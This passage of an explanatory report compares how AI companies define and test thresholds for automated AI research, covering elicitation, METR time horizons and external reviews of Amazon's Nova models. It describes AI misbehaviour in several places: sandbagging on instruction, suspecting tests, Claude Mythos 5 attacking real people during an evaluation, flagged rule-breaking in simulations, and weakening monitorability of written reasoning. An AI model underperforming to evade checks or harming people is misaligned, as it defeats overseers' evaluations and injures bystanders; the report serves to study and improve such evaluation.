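where C₁ and C₂ are the scores of an earlier and a later model from the same company, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates, at least three months apart. A company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times r₀, its rate in a fixed earlier period. The period has to stay fixed. If the baseline kept rising with each new model, a company could accelerate for years without ever breaking the trend.

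Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read off a chart in the company's documentation. The model scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 just over four months earlier. That is about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 before, so progress had become about 2.7 times faster, well short of five times. The rate had more than doubled, but this does not mean that the model had reached Anthropic's threshold, because Anthropic uses a different baseline and also considers what caused the acceleration.

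### What the other companies do above the line

At all three companies, crossing a threshold has some consequence for work inside the company. OpenAI would halt development at its Critical level, but in April 2025 it had not yet specified the safeguards that would let it resume, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

Google recommends stronger security for its automation level than for its acceleration level, because someone who stole a fully automated researcher and had enough computing power could use it to reach very dangerous capabilities quickly. It emphasises that the whole field would have to adopt the higher standard. Google's deployment safeguards cover high-risk internal use as well as release, but it does not require them for further development.

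Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, and finish a set of ambitious research projects on security. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry but does not promise to meet it alone. Under that standard, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and its controls should restrain everyone, including the chief executive.

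### How Anthropic's definition changed

Anthropic has revised its definition more often than other developers, and its reasons show how hard this threshold is to word. Its first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication (roughly, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help) but none for AI research. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.

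In March 2025, Anthropic split its new threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency. If a model reached the lower level, the company had to identify the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them.

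On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower threshold, but wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed it. Two weeks later, Anthropic published a rewritten policy without that threshold. It had already promised to report on sabotage risk from every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The new policy also had a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers some of the same danger. Both points help defend Anthropic against the obvious criticism that it moved the line just as its models got there.

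The rewritten policy described the remaining threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic ruled out that reading. In its example, computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because results also depend on factors such as how many experiments the company can run.

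By April, Anthropic's comparison was with the progress it would have expected without significant help from AI. Under this comparison, a laboratory's pace can count as doubled even if it has not accelerated. Suppose a laboratory used to gain 10 points a year on some index and still does with AI's help, but good ideas are now so much harder to find that it would gain only 5 without AI.

Under the April wording, this laboratory could meet the doubling condition. In July, Anthropic added that the pace must also be double the fastest it had sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. The laboratory would now need 20 points. Anthropic also now requires that a continuation of the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it "could". The company explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic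 self-improvement, and that a steady pace might continue without speeding up.

This is reasonable if the worry is runaway acceleration, but it leaves out the loss of oversight. In the example, AI produces half of the progress, and the people in charge may understand less of it each year.

Anthropic still listed the July version as its latest in early December 2026. The phrase "observe or expect" in that version mattered in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company determined that month that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

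### A laboratory at double speed

In a hypothetical AI laboratory, the newest model writes 90% of the laboratory's code. Over the past year, progress has been twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI began to help. People still choose the research directions because the model is bad at choosing them.

These figures could be consistent. If coding used to take 55% of the staff's time and the model does 90% of it almost instantly, the staff could do the same work in about half the time. The pace of progress would double only if computing power and everything else kept up, which the example assumes.

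| Definition | Has the model reached it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | People still do an essential part of the research |
| OpenAI, High | Probably | Each researcher has something like a capable engineer to help |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | The pace is two times faster, not five, and the model is a poor research scientist |
| Google, acceleration | Probably | A doubling seems "substantial", but Google gives no figure |
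| Google, automation | Probably not | Teams that choose directions still need people |
| Anthropic, lower level of 2025 | Unclear | Entry-level researchers do more than write code |
| Anthropic, July 2026, replacing staff | No | The model cannot replace the people who choose directions |
| Anthropic, July 2026, pace | Yes, if further acceleration seems likely | The pace has doubled, and AI is a plausible cause |
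| Anterola and colleagues | No | Progress is not five times faster than trend |

None of the definitions mentions the share of code that AI writes, though that figure is easy to collect. A model could write nearly all of a laboratory's code and barely speed up its research if coding had not been slowing the researchers down.

Whether the model has reached Google's automation level depends on what "any" means in the definition. The model is below the level if "any" means "every", but it might already have reached it if automating one team is enough, because that could be a team that mostly writes data-processing software.

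Whether a model has reached a threshold can also depend on why people choose the research directions. If the model would choose well but the company leaves the choice to its staff as a precaution, the daily work looks the same as it would if the model chose badly. Yet the model may have reached Anthropic's threshold for replacing staff. It may also have reached Amazon's, if it could handle deployment too and would build dangerous successors. To find out, the company would have to let the model choose for a while and compare the results, which is what the precaution is meant to avoid.

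If progress then ran five times faster than trend for several months, the laboratory would reach OpenAI's Critical level and the minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose. The model would still be below Amazon's threshold as long as it needed people to set the direction.

### The case for a late line

Drawing the line later produces fewer false alarms. Anthropic, for example, came to think that its 2023 replication threshold was too early. When it demoted the threshold, the company said that the abilities it originally had in mind would not require its next set of safeguards. If a model had reached those abilities before then, Anthropic would have had to add safeguards that it later considered unnecessary.

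Early signs are also hard to interpret. Companies may use AI heavily without gaining much from it, and Toner and colleagues cite research in which AI tools slowed some software developers down. Some of the workshop's participants expected automation to level off well before it was complete. If they are right, a company with an early line would take burdensome precautions against something that was never going to happen. By contrast, if a model reached Amazon's line, hardly anyone could dispute that a major change had occurred.

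What a company plans to do once a model crosses the line affects where it can credibly draw it. Google expects the security it recommends at its automation level to slow innovation substantially. Few companies would accept such a slowdown if a model had only made their engineers somewhat more productive.

### The case for an early line

A company that draws its line late has to build the required protections while its models are improving fastest. If that takes a year, its models advance by one year's worth of progress at the ordinary pace, two years' worth at double the pace, and five years' worth at five times the pace. The company could pause while it prepares, but neither Amazon nor Anthropic promises to do so in every case.

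Measurement adds to the delay, because OpenAI's fivefold pace must last for several months before it counts. In three months at that pace, the company would make fifteen months of ordinary progress. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal is also backward-looking. It measures the jump in ability from one model to the next, but that jump happens before the newer model can help with research, so the next one may be larger.

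The evidence may also become less trustworthy as AI systems approach the line. Anthropic warns that at its threshold, AI systems might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and be good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. A company that draws its line earlier can still judge whether it has been crossed from work its own staff have done and understood.

More data may not settle the disagreement between people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect a plateau. They have different assumptions about how AI research works, so both can see the same figures as confirming their view. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. A company that waits for unmistakable danger may therefore get no warning before it arrives. The case for drawing the line early is stronger for automated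 AI research than for weapons, where a company can stop before release and keep the model away from most of the people who might misuse it.

When a model crosses an early line, the company could respond with closer monitoring, faster work on security and an outside review, and save a halt for a later line. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a situation in which such thresholds would be useful. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

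Google has gone furthest towards such a system with its "tracked" levels, which call for proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at GovAI, calls this good practice and suggests that other companies consider it. But Google has no tracked level for a model that modestly speeds up research. The tracked level it groups with AI research covers whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. The commentary calls that definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model has reached the level. Amazon has no level before the critical one, so its framework requires no new safeguards for automated research while a model still needs people for any essential part of the work.

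## How is a threshold turned into tests?

Developers can rarely test directly whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they run proxy tests and use the results to argue whether the model has the capability they are worried about. People who accept the test results can still disagree about that argument.

### From a sentence to a verdict

To test for Amazon's automated AI research threshold, for example, a tester would start from the threat model and break the capability into parts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four stages of AI research: generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Amazon's threshold also covers deployment.

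The tester then looks for a proxy test for each part. Running experiments requires writing code, which many benchmarks already test. To test how well a model chooses ideas, the tester can show it two research ideas and ask which will perform better on benchmarks. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at this, but also find that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and neglect the rest of the research process. If a part of the threshold has no proxy test, someone has to judge it without one.

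Testers then try to draw out the most the model can do, a step called elicitation. A model that gets one attempt and no tools will usually do worse than the same model with a code editor, a search engine and several hours to work. Testers try different prompts and build "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. They may also train the model further on similar tasks. They are trying to match what a determined user, or a thief who had the model's weights, could get out of it.

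The developer should set an alert level before it runs the tests. Otherwise, it could look at the scores and set the level just above them. The level should be well below the point where the developer thinks the danger begins, as with Google's alert thresholds. The margin has to cover any capabilities the testers failed to draw out and any improvement before the next round of tests.

If the model stays below the alert level on every test, it is usually easy to conclude that it has not crossed the threshold. If it reaches that level on any test, experts read the records of what it did. They check whether it solved the tasks or exploited a flaw in the scoring, and whether it failed some of them only because a tool broke. They also consider whether the steps it could not do would stop a real attacker, and they may ask for harder tests.

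Their judgement then goes to the executives who sign off on the verdict. The developer should state in advance what it will do if the result is unclear.

### Benchmarks, red teams and controlled studies

A benchmark is the cheapest kind of test. A developer can run the same one on every new model, which makes it useful for tracking trends and for early warning. But it usually measures a model working alone on tasks with clear answers, while real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and involves several projects at once. Chan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer but may not show how far away it is. Scores also depend on the scaffolding, so two laboratories can get different results from the same model.

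In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. A virologist might spend several days asking about a hazardous procedure and judge whether the answers would work in a laboratory. An expert can notice when fluent instructions leave out a crucial step, which an automatic scorer could miss. If the expert gets a complete and correct answer, the model has the knowledge. It is less clear how much the model would help a novice, because the expert knew which questions to ask and which answers to ignore. If the expert gets nothing useful, another expert with more time might still succeed.

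A controlled uplift study randomly assigns people to work with or without the model. It is the only one of these methods that measures uplift directly, but it is slow and expensive, and the developer may have a newer model by the time it ends. Participants have to work on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and they may be less persistent than people who want to cause harm. Recruiting a control group also gets harder as people become unwilling to work without AI.

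Chan and colleagues propose comparing how people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI perform on AI research tasks. If the mixed teams do better than AI alone, people are still contributing, and the model has not replaced them on that task. When the people mostly review the AI's output, a better result means that human review still helps, but it doesn't show this when people and AI split the work and never interact.

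The choice of tasks also affects the result. Teams of humans and AI do better on long, ambiguous problems, while AI alone does better on well-defined problems that can run in parallel. A developer could therefore make its model look nearer to or further from Amazon's threshold by changing the mix of tasks.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

One easy test can be enough to show that a model is below a threshold. Suppose that automating research requires the ability to fix a simple bug in a training program. If a model cannot do this even with good elicitation, it cannot automate research, and evaluators do not need to give it harder tests.

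Failing a task rules out a capability only if the task is necessary for it. AI systems do not acquire abilities in the same order as people, so a model may fail at something any junior researcher can do and still reach the same goal by another route. For example, a biology model that cannot read a photograph of a gel might do well if the user describes the photograph in words. The best tasks for ruling out a capability are those with no workaround.

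Success on the easy task proves much less. A model that can fix the fault may still be bad at choosing experiments, and a model that passes every available proxy test may lack an ability that none of the tests measured. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. This is some evidence that high scores can overstate how close a model is to replacing staff. It is not evidence that models are safe where weapons are concerned, because a model could be dangerous there without being nearly as good as an employee.

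Easy tests can rule out a capability only while models still fail them. As models improve, they saturate these tests, and developers need harder ones, which cost more. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of human comparisons for 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours in total, and their time could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

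A model that passes the easy tests but has not shown the dangerous capability could be on either side of the threshold, so developers rely more on judgement. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic published the results of a survey asking staff whether the model "could completely automate a junior ML researcher". The staff know the job better than any benchmark designer, but Chan and colleagues warn that people may overrate a tool because it is new, or underrate it once they are used to it and expect more.

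### What repeated failure can show

Even if a model fails every time, the tester may have been unlucky. Suppose a model attempts a task n times without success. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
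|---|---|
| 6 | about 39% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |

Six failures in a row are therefore consistent with a model that succeeds more than a third of the time. Whether 60 failures are enough depends on the danger. At a true success rate of 5%, an attacker who can make 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

A single success would change the conclusion much more than another failure. One success in 60 attempts would raise the upper bound only to about 8%, but it would prove that the model can sometimes do the task.

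The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Both assumptions are often wrong. A tester might reach 60 attempts by having the model try six tasks ten times each. If the model always solves a given task or never does, repeating the task adds no information, so the tester has only six useful results and the bound goes back up to 39%. The formula also assumes that the scoring is correct. A single missed success would invalidate the calculation.

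Above all, the attempts must resemble the real task. Someone who wants to break into a company may have a month, a team and the option of changing tools halfway through. Sixty failures by a model working alone for an hour put no useful limit on what that person could do with its help. Running 600 attempts would lower the upper bound on the model's success rate in the test, but the test would still be too unlike the real task.

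A tester who wants to rule out a capability should make the test easier than the real task. For example, a simulated network with no defenders is easier to break into than a similar network with a security team, so a model that cannot break into the first probably cannot break into the second either. If the test is harder than the real task, perhaps because the model has too little time, failing it is little evidence that the model lacks the capability.

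### How a test can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model solves each problem in a test one time in ten. A tester who allows one attempt per problem will record a success rate of about 10%. But a user who can recognise a correct answer, for instance by running the model's code, has a 65% chance of getting at least one in ten attempts at a problem. A low score therefore means little unless the developer reports how many attempts it allowed, which tools the model had and how long the model worked.

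Safeguards have a similar effect if testers leave them on. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block them. Suppose a model refuses 60 tasks out of 100 and solves 20 of the other 40. Its success rate is 20% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the tester leaves them out. The lower figure is closer to what an ordinary user would get, but the higher one is more relevant to a capability threshold because it is closer to what someone who stole the model could get after training the refusals away. The higher figure could still be wrong, because the refused tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. Testing a version of the model without refusal training avoids this problem.

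A model might also sandbag, or perform below its ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that models can sometimes sandbag when a tester tells them to. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, published by the law firm CMS in January 2026, notes that AISI had not yet found any that tried to do so spontaneously. Because models are able to sandbag, a developer that relies on a low score needs some reason to think that the model performed as well as it could.

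One way to check whether test results are misleading is to read the reasoning that a model writes while it works. METR used another AI system to do this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which can make a score too high. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

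This check is only as reliable as the model's written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If a model can plan without writing the plan down, written reasoning that shows no sign of holding back is weaker evidence that the model did its best.

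Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives an example from a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of episodes, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and can do either without changing its behaviour.

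Anthropic tried to measure how awareness of being tested affected behaviour in its own audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the internal evidence linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed what the model did, or by how much. Without such an estimate, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the audit results up or down.

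A model that suspects it is being tested might behave unusually well, hold back an ability that it expects would get it restricted, or behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that it is in a simulation.

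### METR's measurements in November 2026

The best-known measure of progress towards automated AI research is METR's time horizon. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person ten hours, though it may finish them much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long a human expert takes over each task, has the model attempt them all, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. In its basic form, the curve is

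P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with answers that testers can check.

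The models did worse on work that depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For Amazon's threshold, the failure to design useful evaluations matters more than the 27 hours, because designing evaluations is part of the work a model would have to take over.

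Kinniment and colleagues also found that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. The tasks behind METR's original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Once models could do most of them, the estimates became very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Longer tasks help only for a while, because at the current rate horizons would grow from eight hours to 32 in a little over seven months.

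A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people does not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

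The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal differences between people, would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's data are therefore better suited to a threshold based on the pace of progress, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, than to one that requires a fixed level of ability.

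These figures also imply that an alert level may have to be far below its threshold. A developer that considers a 40-hour horizon dangerous and tests its models every six months would need an alert level no higher than about 12.5 hours, because horizons would grow about 3.2-fold between tests. If the measured horizon might also be too short by a factor of 2.3, the alert level would have to drop to about 5.5 hours. An alert level that low would produce many false alarms, but the developer could raise it by testing more often or measuring human times more carefully.

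### Measuring the company as well as the model

A model can do well on every test but change little about how a company works, because people have to fit it into their work and check what it produces. Chan and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, propose 14 metrics for tracking automation, including some that are tests of models and others that describe the company.

One measure is how researchers spend their time. Software would classify the activity on a researcher's screen, such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing an AI system or reviewing its output. The company would then report the average share of time spent on each activity and track it over several months. A shift from researchers doing experiments themselves to directing AI systems that do them would be strong evidence of automation. The data would also show how much time people spend checking the AI's work.

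Time is an imperfect measure. Reviewing AI output for an hour may take more mental effort than coding for an hour, and the software cannot record time someone spends thinking about a problem on the way home. Researchers may also change activities because the company has new priorities. The tracking also raises privacy concerns.

A company could also list the actions that its AI systems may take without human approval. The list would show whether people choose the experiments only because the company doesn't allow the AI to choose them. The number of researchers is harder to interpret, because a company might employ fewer if AI does their work or hire more if AI makes each one more valuable. The number could keep rising until shortly before full automation.

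Several of the metrics concern loss of oversight. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. To track it, a company could check a random sample of AI-written code and analyses and record how many had faults, how serious the faults were, and whether people found them before or after the work was in use. It could also record attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together, because a rise in faults would be more worrying if the company was also using AI for more of its important decisions.

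Data from inside companies can also suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on OpenAI's and Google's internal tasks with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the comparison mixes different kinds of task and the extrapolated horizons are estimates. But the gap is large enough to be a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of what AI can do in a working laboratory.

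Company metrics cannot replace tests of models. They show what has happened since people started using a model, whereas a test can give a warning before anyone relies on it. Metrics also don't trigger anything unless a framework states which value would count as crossing a threshold. The most revealing metrics are often commercially sensitive, and Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share some of them only with auditors or governments. Even an auditor with access may be unable to publish the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

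## What did external reviewers check on Amazon's Nova models?

Amazon published evaluations of two models against its thresholds, Nova Premier in July 2025 and Nova 2.0 Lite in January 2026. METR reviewed the evidence on automated AI research for both models, and Nemesys Insights, a specialist firm, studied how much the models could help with weapons. Neither reviewer found that a model had crossed a threshold, but Amazon's summaries make stronger claims than the findings it published. Amazon named no outside reviewer for its cyber tests.

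| Threshold | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | METR reviewed transcripts and logs from Amazon's tests | METR reviewed transcripts and scores from Amazon's tests |
| Weapons | Nemesys had experts grade the model's answers to 120 prompts | Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants |
| Cyberattacks | Amazon's own security teams tested the model | Red teams tested the model, with no outside reviewer named |

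### Six transcripts from Nova Premier

In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues at Amazon describe their tests of what was then the company's most capable model for text, images and video. They used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, to find out whether Premier could do research by itself. Each task provides unfinished code, a limited amount of computing power and a goal. The model edits the code, runs a scoring program and tries again, without human help.

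In one task, Premier had to repair a language model with a corrupted embedding layer, the part that turns words into numbers. It worked out from error messages that the damaged model had 13 layers and rebuilt it, but its submission crashed during scoring. In another, it had to rebuild a language model using only a few permitted operations. This submission ran but was no real improvement on the model it started from. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 7.84, equivalent to guessing among roughly 2,500 equally likely words. Premier also had to speed up a training script without altering its result. It found several sensible changes, but Krishna and colleagues do not report how much time these saved.

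Amazon gave METR the full transcripts of six tasks that it considered representative. METR removed errors caused by the software around the model, rescored the submissions by hand, and found that every solution either did not work or was materially worse than the reference solution. It saw no sign that refusals were masking the model's abilities, and thought that more runs would almost certainly support the same conclusion.

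METR therefore concluded that Premier had not crossed Amazon's threshold, which describes AI that could replace human researchers entirely. It thought better prompts or modest further training were unlikely to change this conclusion, but advised Amazon to retest the model as it changed.

This conclusion seems sound despite the small number of tasks. Six failures cannot establish a precise success rate, but METR did not need one, because a model that submits broken code for well-defined engineering tasks is far from able to run a laboratory. Readers have to trust Amazon's account of the review, since Krishna and colleagues summarise METR's findings on Premier instead of reproducing them.

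### Simulations with the filters on

Amazon also ran 100 rounds of simulation. In each round, an AI system generated a scenario, and several copies of the model cooperated or competed to reach a complex research goal. Each copy had its own role, realistic tools and only part of the relevant information. A panel of AI judges then scored the behaviour from clearly unsafe to clearly safe, checking for unsafe tool use, attempts to get around safeguards and disregard for the simulation's rules.

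They flagged 32.2% of the copies of Premier for review, compared with 17.4% for the earlier Nova Pro. Flags appeared in 56% of Premier's scenarios and 33% of Nova Pro's. With 100 scenarios per model, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to Premier's more complex interactions and report that none of the flagged behaviour crossed a threshold. But this test could hardly have shown that Premier had crossed the automated research threshold, because the judges scored how safely the model behaved, not how well it did research. A model that was excellent at research and followed every rule would have received no flags. The increase is better evidence that Premier was more willing to break rules, for which Amazon has no threshold.

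METR read logs from the simulations and looked for early signs of sabotage, strategic deception and reward hacking (gaming the scoring instead of doing the task), but found none. Krishna and colleagues do not say how many logs METR received or whether they included the flagged cases.

METR also noted that Amazon's filters were on during these tests. It recommended repeating some of the tests with the safeguards off, because filters can hide abilities and bad behaviour. Krishna and colleagues do not report that Amazon repeated any of them this way.

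### METR's statement on Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon released Nova 2.0 Lite on 2 December 2025, according to AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2*, an assessment of the model's public documentation. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) appeared eight weeks later, so customers could use the model before they could read what METR thought of it.

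Lite struggled with the same three RE-Bench tasks. When it tried to repair the damaged language model, it copied in weights of the wrong size and did not work out why this failed. It did find, by trial and error, a valid way to speed up the training script. In the task with restricted operations, it tried one design after another but overlooked the need to train the model. Neither evaluation gives an overall RE-Bench score, so readers cannot tell how much better or worse Lite was than Premier.

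Krishna and colleagues list "multi-agent stress tests" among their methods for Lite, but their results include no figures from these simulations. The public therefore cannot tell whether the increase in flagged behaviour continued.

This time, Amazon printed METR's own statement, which is five sentences long. In it, METR affirms two things:

- It believes that Lite does not cross Amazon's threshold for automated AI research.
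- It is more confident, because of additional information from Amazon, that the test results do not "severely underestimate" the model's current risks from automated AI research.

METR relied "primarily on evaluation results that Amazon shared with us", which were RE-Bench transcripts and scores from standard benchmarks. METR does not mention running its own tests.

Some of the additional information was about elicitation, and it helped METR rule out "severe under-elicitation", meaning that Amazon's testers had drawn out far less than the model could do. The testers may still have missed some of what it could do. Ruling out a severe shortfall is probably enough for a model so far below the threshold, but it would not be enough for one close to it.

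Amazon also gave METR enough information to set an upper limit on the time between the model's internal use and its public release. If Amazon had already used Lite internally for a year, a review at release would have come a year too late to warn anyone about that use, and Amazon's researchers might have moved on to a much stronger model. METR does not disclose the limit.

A review of one public model gives limited information about stronger models inside the company. Krishna and colleagues promise safety reports on later Nova models "as they are made generally available". Amazon could use one of those models in its own research for months before releasing it.

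### What Nemesys found on weapons

For Premier, Nemesys chose 120 prompts as indicators of uplift. Half were about synthetic biology and half about microbiology and ways of delivering a biological agent. Nemesys left out questions that appeared word for word in a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, because they might have been in the model's training data. Three experts graded each answer for accuracy, completeness and safety.

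Premier refused 17% of the 120 prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts it definitely should not answer. Krishna and colleagues give this as a 61% failure rate, which implies that about 72 prompts were in that category. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the weapons threshold for biological threats. Any model above the threshold would need this capability, but having it does not show that a model could give a non-expert enough help to build and use a weapon. Nobody in the study tried to carry out the instructions, and no control group tried to find the same information with a search engine. The study covered only biology, while Amazon's threshold also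 includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The finding was still a warning, because the model had some of the necessary abilities. Amazon's framework did not require new safeguards, since it has only one threshold for weapons. Krishna and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory, and promise more rigorous studies of future models.

The evaluation of Lite included the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests knowledge of how to fix problems in complex laboratory procedures, and the results are another reason for concern. Expert virologists score 22.1% on average, even with internet access, while Lite scored 29% and Premier 30%. Answering such questions is much easier than making a weapon, but these scores make it hard to argue that the models stay below the threshold because they lack expert-level knowledge.

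Nemesys's study of Lite was much larger, with nearly 800 participants. It concluded that the model was below the overall weapons threshold, but found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where the model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans.

The two findings appear to conflict. Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon". Read literally, enough help with a radiological weapon would cross it, even if the model were useless for the other three kinds. The most likely explanation is that a better plan is still far from a finished weapon, but Krishna and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They state that Lite was below the threshold in the chemical, biological and nuclear domains, but do not separately address the radiological domain.

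They also omit the size of the uplift, the tasks and the number of people who worked without the model. Even 800 participants may not be many for four domains. If Nemesys had split them evenly across the domains and given the model to half of each group, each domain would have had 100 people with the model and 100 without. With success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the uplift in each domain would be about 14 percentage points.

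Amazon responded to the radiological finding by strengthening its filters and monitoring for relevant topics. This went further than its framework required, because the model was below the threshold. Krishna and colleagues do not report a second study of whether the new filters removed the uplift.

They also write that the results in the other three domains confirm that Amazon's existing safety systems work. This suggests that the participants used Lite with its safeguards on. If so, the study shows how much help an ordinary customer could get, but it may understate the capabilities of the model itself, which Amazon's threshold is based on.

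### Who judged the cyber tests

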